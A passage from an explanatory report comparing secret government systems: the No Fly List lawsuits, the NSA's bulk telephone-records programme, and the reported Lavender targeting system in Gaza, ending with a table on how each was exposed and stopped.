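Gulet Mohamed was a teenager from Virginia when Kuwait detained him in December 2010. He said his captors beat him and the No Fly List then kept him from flying home. In *Mohamed v. Holder*, the government invoked the state secrets privilege and asked the court to dismiss his case. Judge Anthony Trenga read the secret documents, refused to dismiss the case, and held in 2015 that the old procedure for challenging a listing was unconstitutional.

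The wider watchlist has proved harder to challenge. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 Americans complained of long detentions and searches at the border. Anas Elhady said that officers had kept him in a freezing cell until he had to go to hospital. The lawsuit revealed, among other things, that the government let more than 1,400 private organisations use the watchlist. Trenga ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019, but an appeals court reversed him in 2021, holding that delays and searches at the border did not restrict the plaintiffs' freedom enough to entitle them to a better procedure. A traveller ranked highly by the border agency's model would face the same objection.

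In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the government's ability to avoid a ruling by reversing the action being challenged. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said FBI agents had questioned him in Sudan in 2010, told him he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government removed him from the list in 2016 without explanation and argued that he no longer had anything to sue about. It promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information".

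The Court unanimously let the case continue, because that promise didn't rule out listing him again for doing the same things. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but a government that deletes a person's record now has to show that the problem won't recur before the deletion can end the lawsuit. Australia had similarly avoided an early ruling on Robodebt by dropping Masterton's debt.

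No court has ordered the government to abolish either list, and both still exist.

### The NSA's telephone records

Unlike people the government stops at an airport, the Americans whose telephone records the NSA collected had no sign that anything was wrong. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency began collecting records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 it did so under orders from the surveillance court, which interpreted a law on obtaining "relevant" business records to cover nearly every call a telephone company handled. The number of people affected was classified but must have been many millions.

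The system was a searchable database, not AI. An analyst could enter a suspicious phone number and examine its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, the first step would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000.

Secret oversight caught some of the abuses. In January 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton then required the agency, for about six months, to get the court's permission for individual searches. But the court kept renewing the collection, and the public heard nothing of his order.

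On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order to a Verizon subsidiary, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The ACLU was a customer of that subsidiary, so it could use the order to show that the government had collected its records. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* had lacked such proof just over three months earlier. Larry Klayman, who also sued, persuaded a judge that the programme was probably unconstitutional, but an appeals court set that decision aside, partly because he used a different Verizon company. Suing the telephone companies instead had become much harder in 2008, when Congress gave them immunity for earlier help with surveillance.

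The government defended the programme as a vital tool against terrorism. The privacy board's members had security clearances, so they could check this claim. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the records had made a "concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The records had helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. The two dissenters thought that the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the records might still prove useful.

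In May 2015 an appeals court ruled for the ACLU that the law didn't authorise the collection, but it let the programme continue while Congress debated. Congress banned bulk collection the following month, and the programme ended on 29 November 2015. Under its replacement, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records after finding that it had received some it had no right to hold, and it gave up the replacement programme early in 2019.

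### Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a machine learning system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

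The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. The army then allowed staff to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This estimate is rough, because the number of names changed with the cut-off score, and the staff who checked the sample may have relied on the same intelligence as the system.

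The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently under international law. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the Guardian found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown militants. But the lecture doesn't corroborate the 37,000 names or the 20-second checks, which rest only on the officers' accounts.

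Logs of the scores, the strikes and the time analysts spent on each name would probably settle most of this. No outside body appears to have published an audit based on such logs, and it isn't publicly known whether the army still uses Lavender. Reporters and human rights groups can count the dead and examine bombed buildings, but they can't tell from that evidence which system suggested a target. People who were wrongly identified would be best placed to complain, but they may have been killed as a result of the error.

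### How the cases compare

| System | Type | People affected | What hid it | When it ran | What exposed it | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Simple rule | About 433,000 | Confidential legal advice and cabinet papers | 2015–2019 | Complaints and lawsuits, then a royal commission | The government, facing lawsuits |
| MiDAS | Written rules | About 44,000 wrongly accused | Notices that explained little | 2013–2015, without human review | Lawsuits and reporters, then the agency's review | The agency, after a lawsuit |
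| SyRI | Probably scoring rules | Unknown; 137 risk reports in one project | Undisclosed risk model | 2014–2020 | Campaigners and their lawsuit | A court |
| Houston teacher scores | Statistical model | Teachers in tested subjects | Trade secrecy | About 2011–2016 | A lawsuit | The school district, during the lawsuit |
| No Fly List | Database | About 81,000 in 2016 | Refusal to confirm or deny | 2001 to the present | Lawsuits by stopped passengers | Nobody; courts changed the complaints procedure |
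| NSA telephone records | Database | Many millions | Classification | 2001–2015 | A leak | Congress |
| Lavender | Machine learning, according to officers | Up to 37,000 marked | Military secrecy | Reported from 2023; current use unknown | Anonymous officers | Nobody, as far as is known |

In the civilian cases, no official inquiry forced a halt before people sued. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt two years before Masterton and Amato went to court, but cleared it, and the royal commission began only after the scheme had ended. Australians and Michiganders received demands for money, and Houston's teachers received scores, so they had something to show a lawyer. Even people whose data SyRI searched could read in the official gazette that a project was starting. The privacy board's inquiry and the successful lawsuit over the telephone records came after a leak. Lavender was also leaked,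 but nothing comparable has followed.

The No Fly List doesn't fit this division because it is a national security system, yet lawsuits forced changes to it without a leak. Those lawsuits were possible because airline staff had to turn people away in person. The most important factor was probably whether a system produced a decision that someone could see and survive to challenge. Classification makes that less likely but doesn't always prevent it. The border agency's model is closer to the No Fly List than to the telephone records, because it leads to detentions.

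Only SyRI ended directly because of a final court order. In Australia, Michigan and Houston, officials stopped while a lawsuit was under way, and the appeals court that found the telephone programme unlawful left it to Congress to end it. A lawsuit can therefore be effective without a judgment, by making officials take legal advice, answer questions under oath or estimate what a defeat would cost. But a government can also stop just in time to keep its documents secret, as Australia did until the royal commission opened them.

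These seven cases can't show how often secret government systems go wrong, because the table includes only systems that someone exposed. A system that nobody has exposed may be harming people now or working well. Successful secret audits are missing for the same reason. If an inspector general persuaded an agency to retire a bad model on a classified network last year, the public would probably not know. Even Judge Walton's restrictions on the NSA became public only in September 2013, more than four years after he imposed them and three months after the leak.
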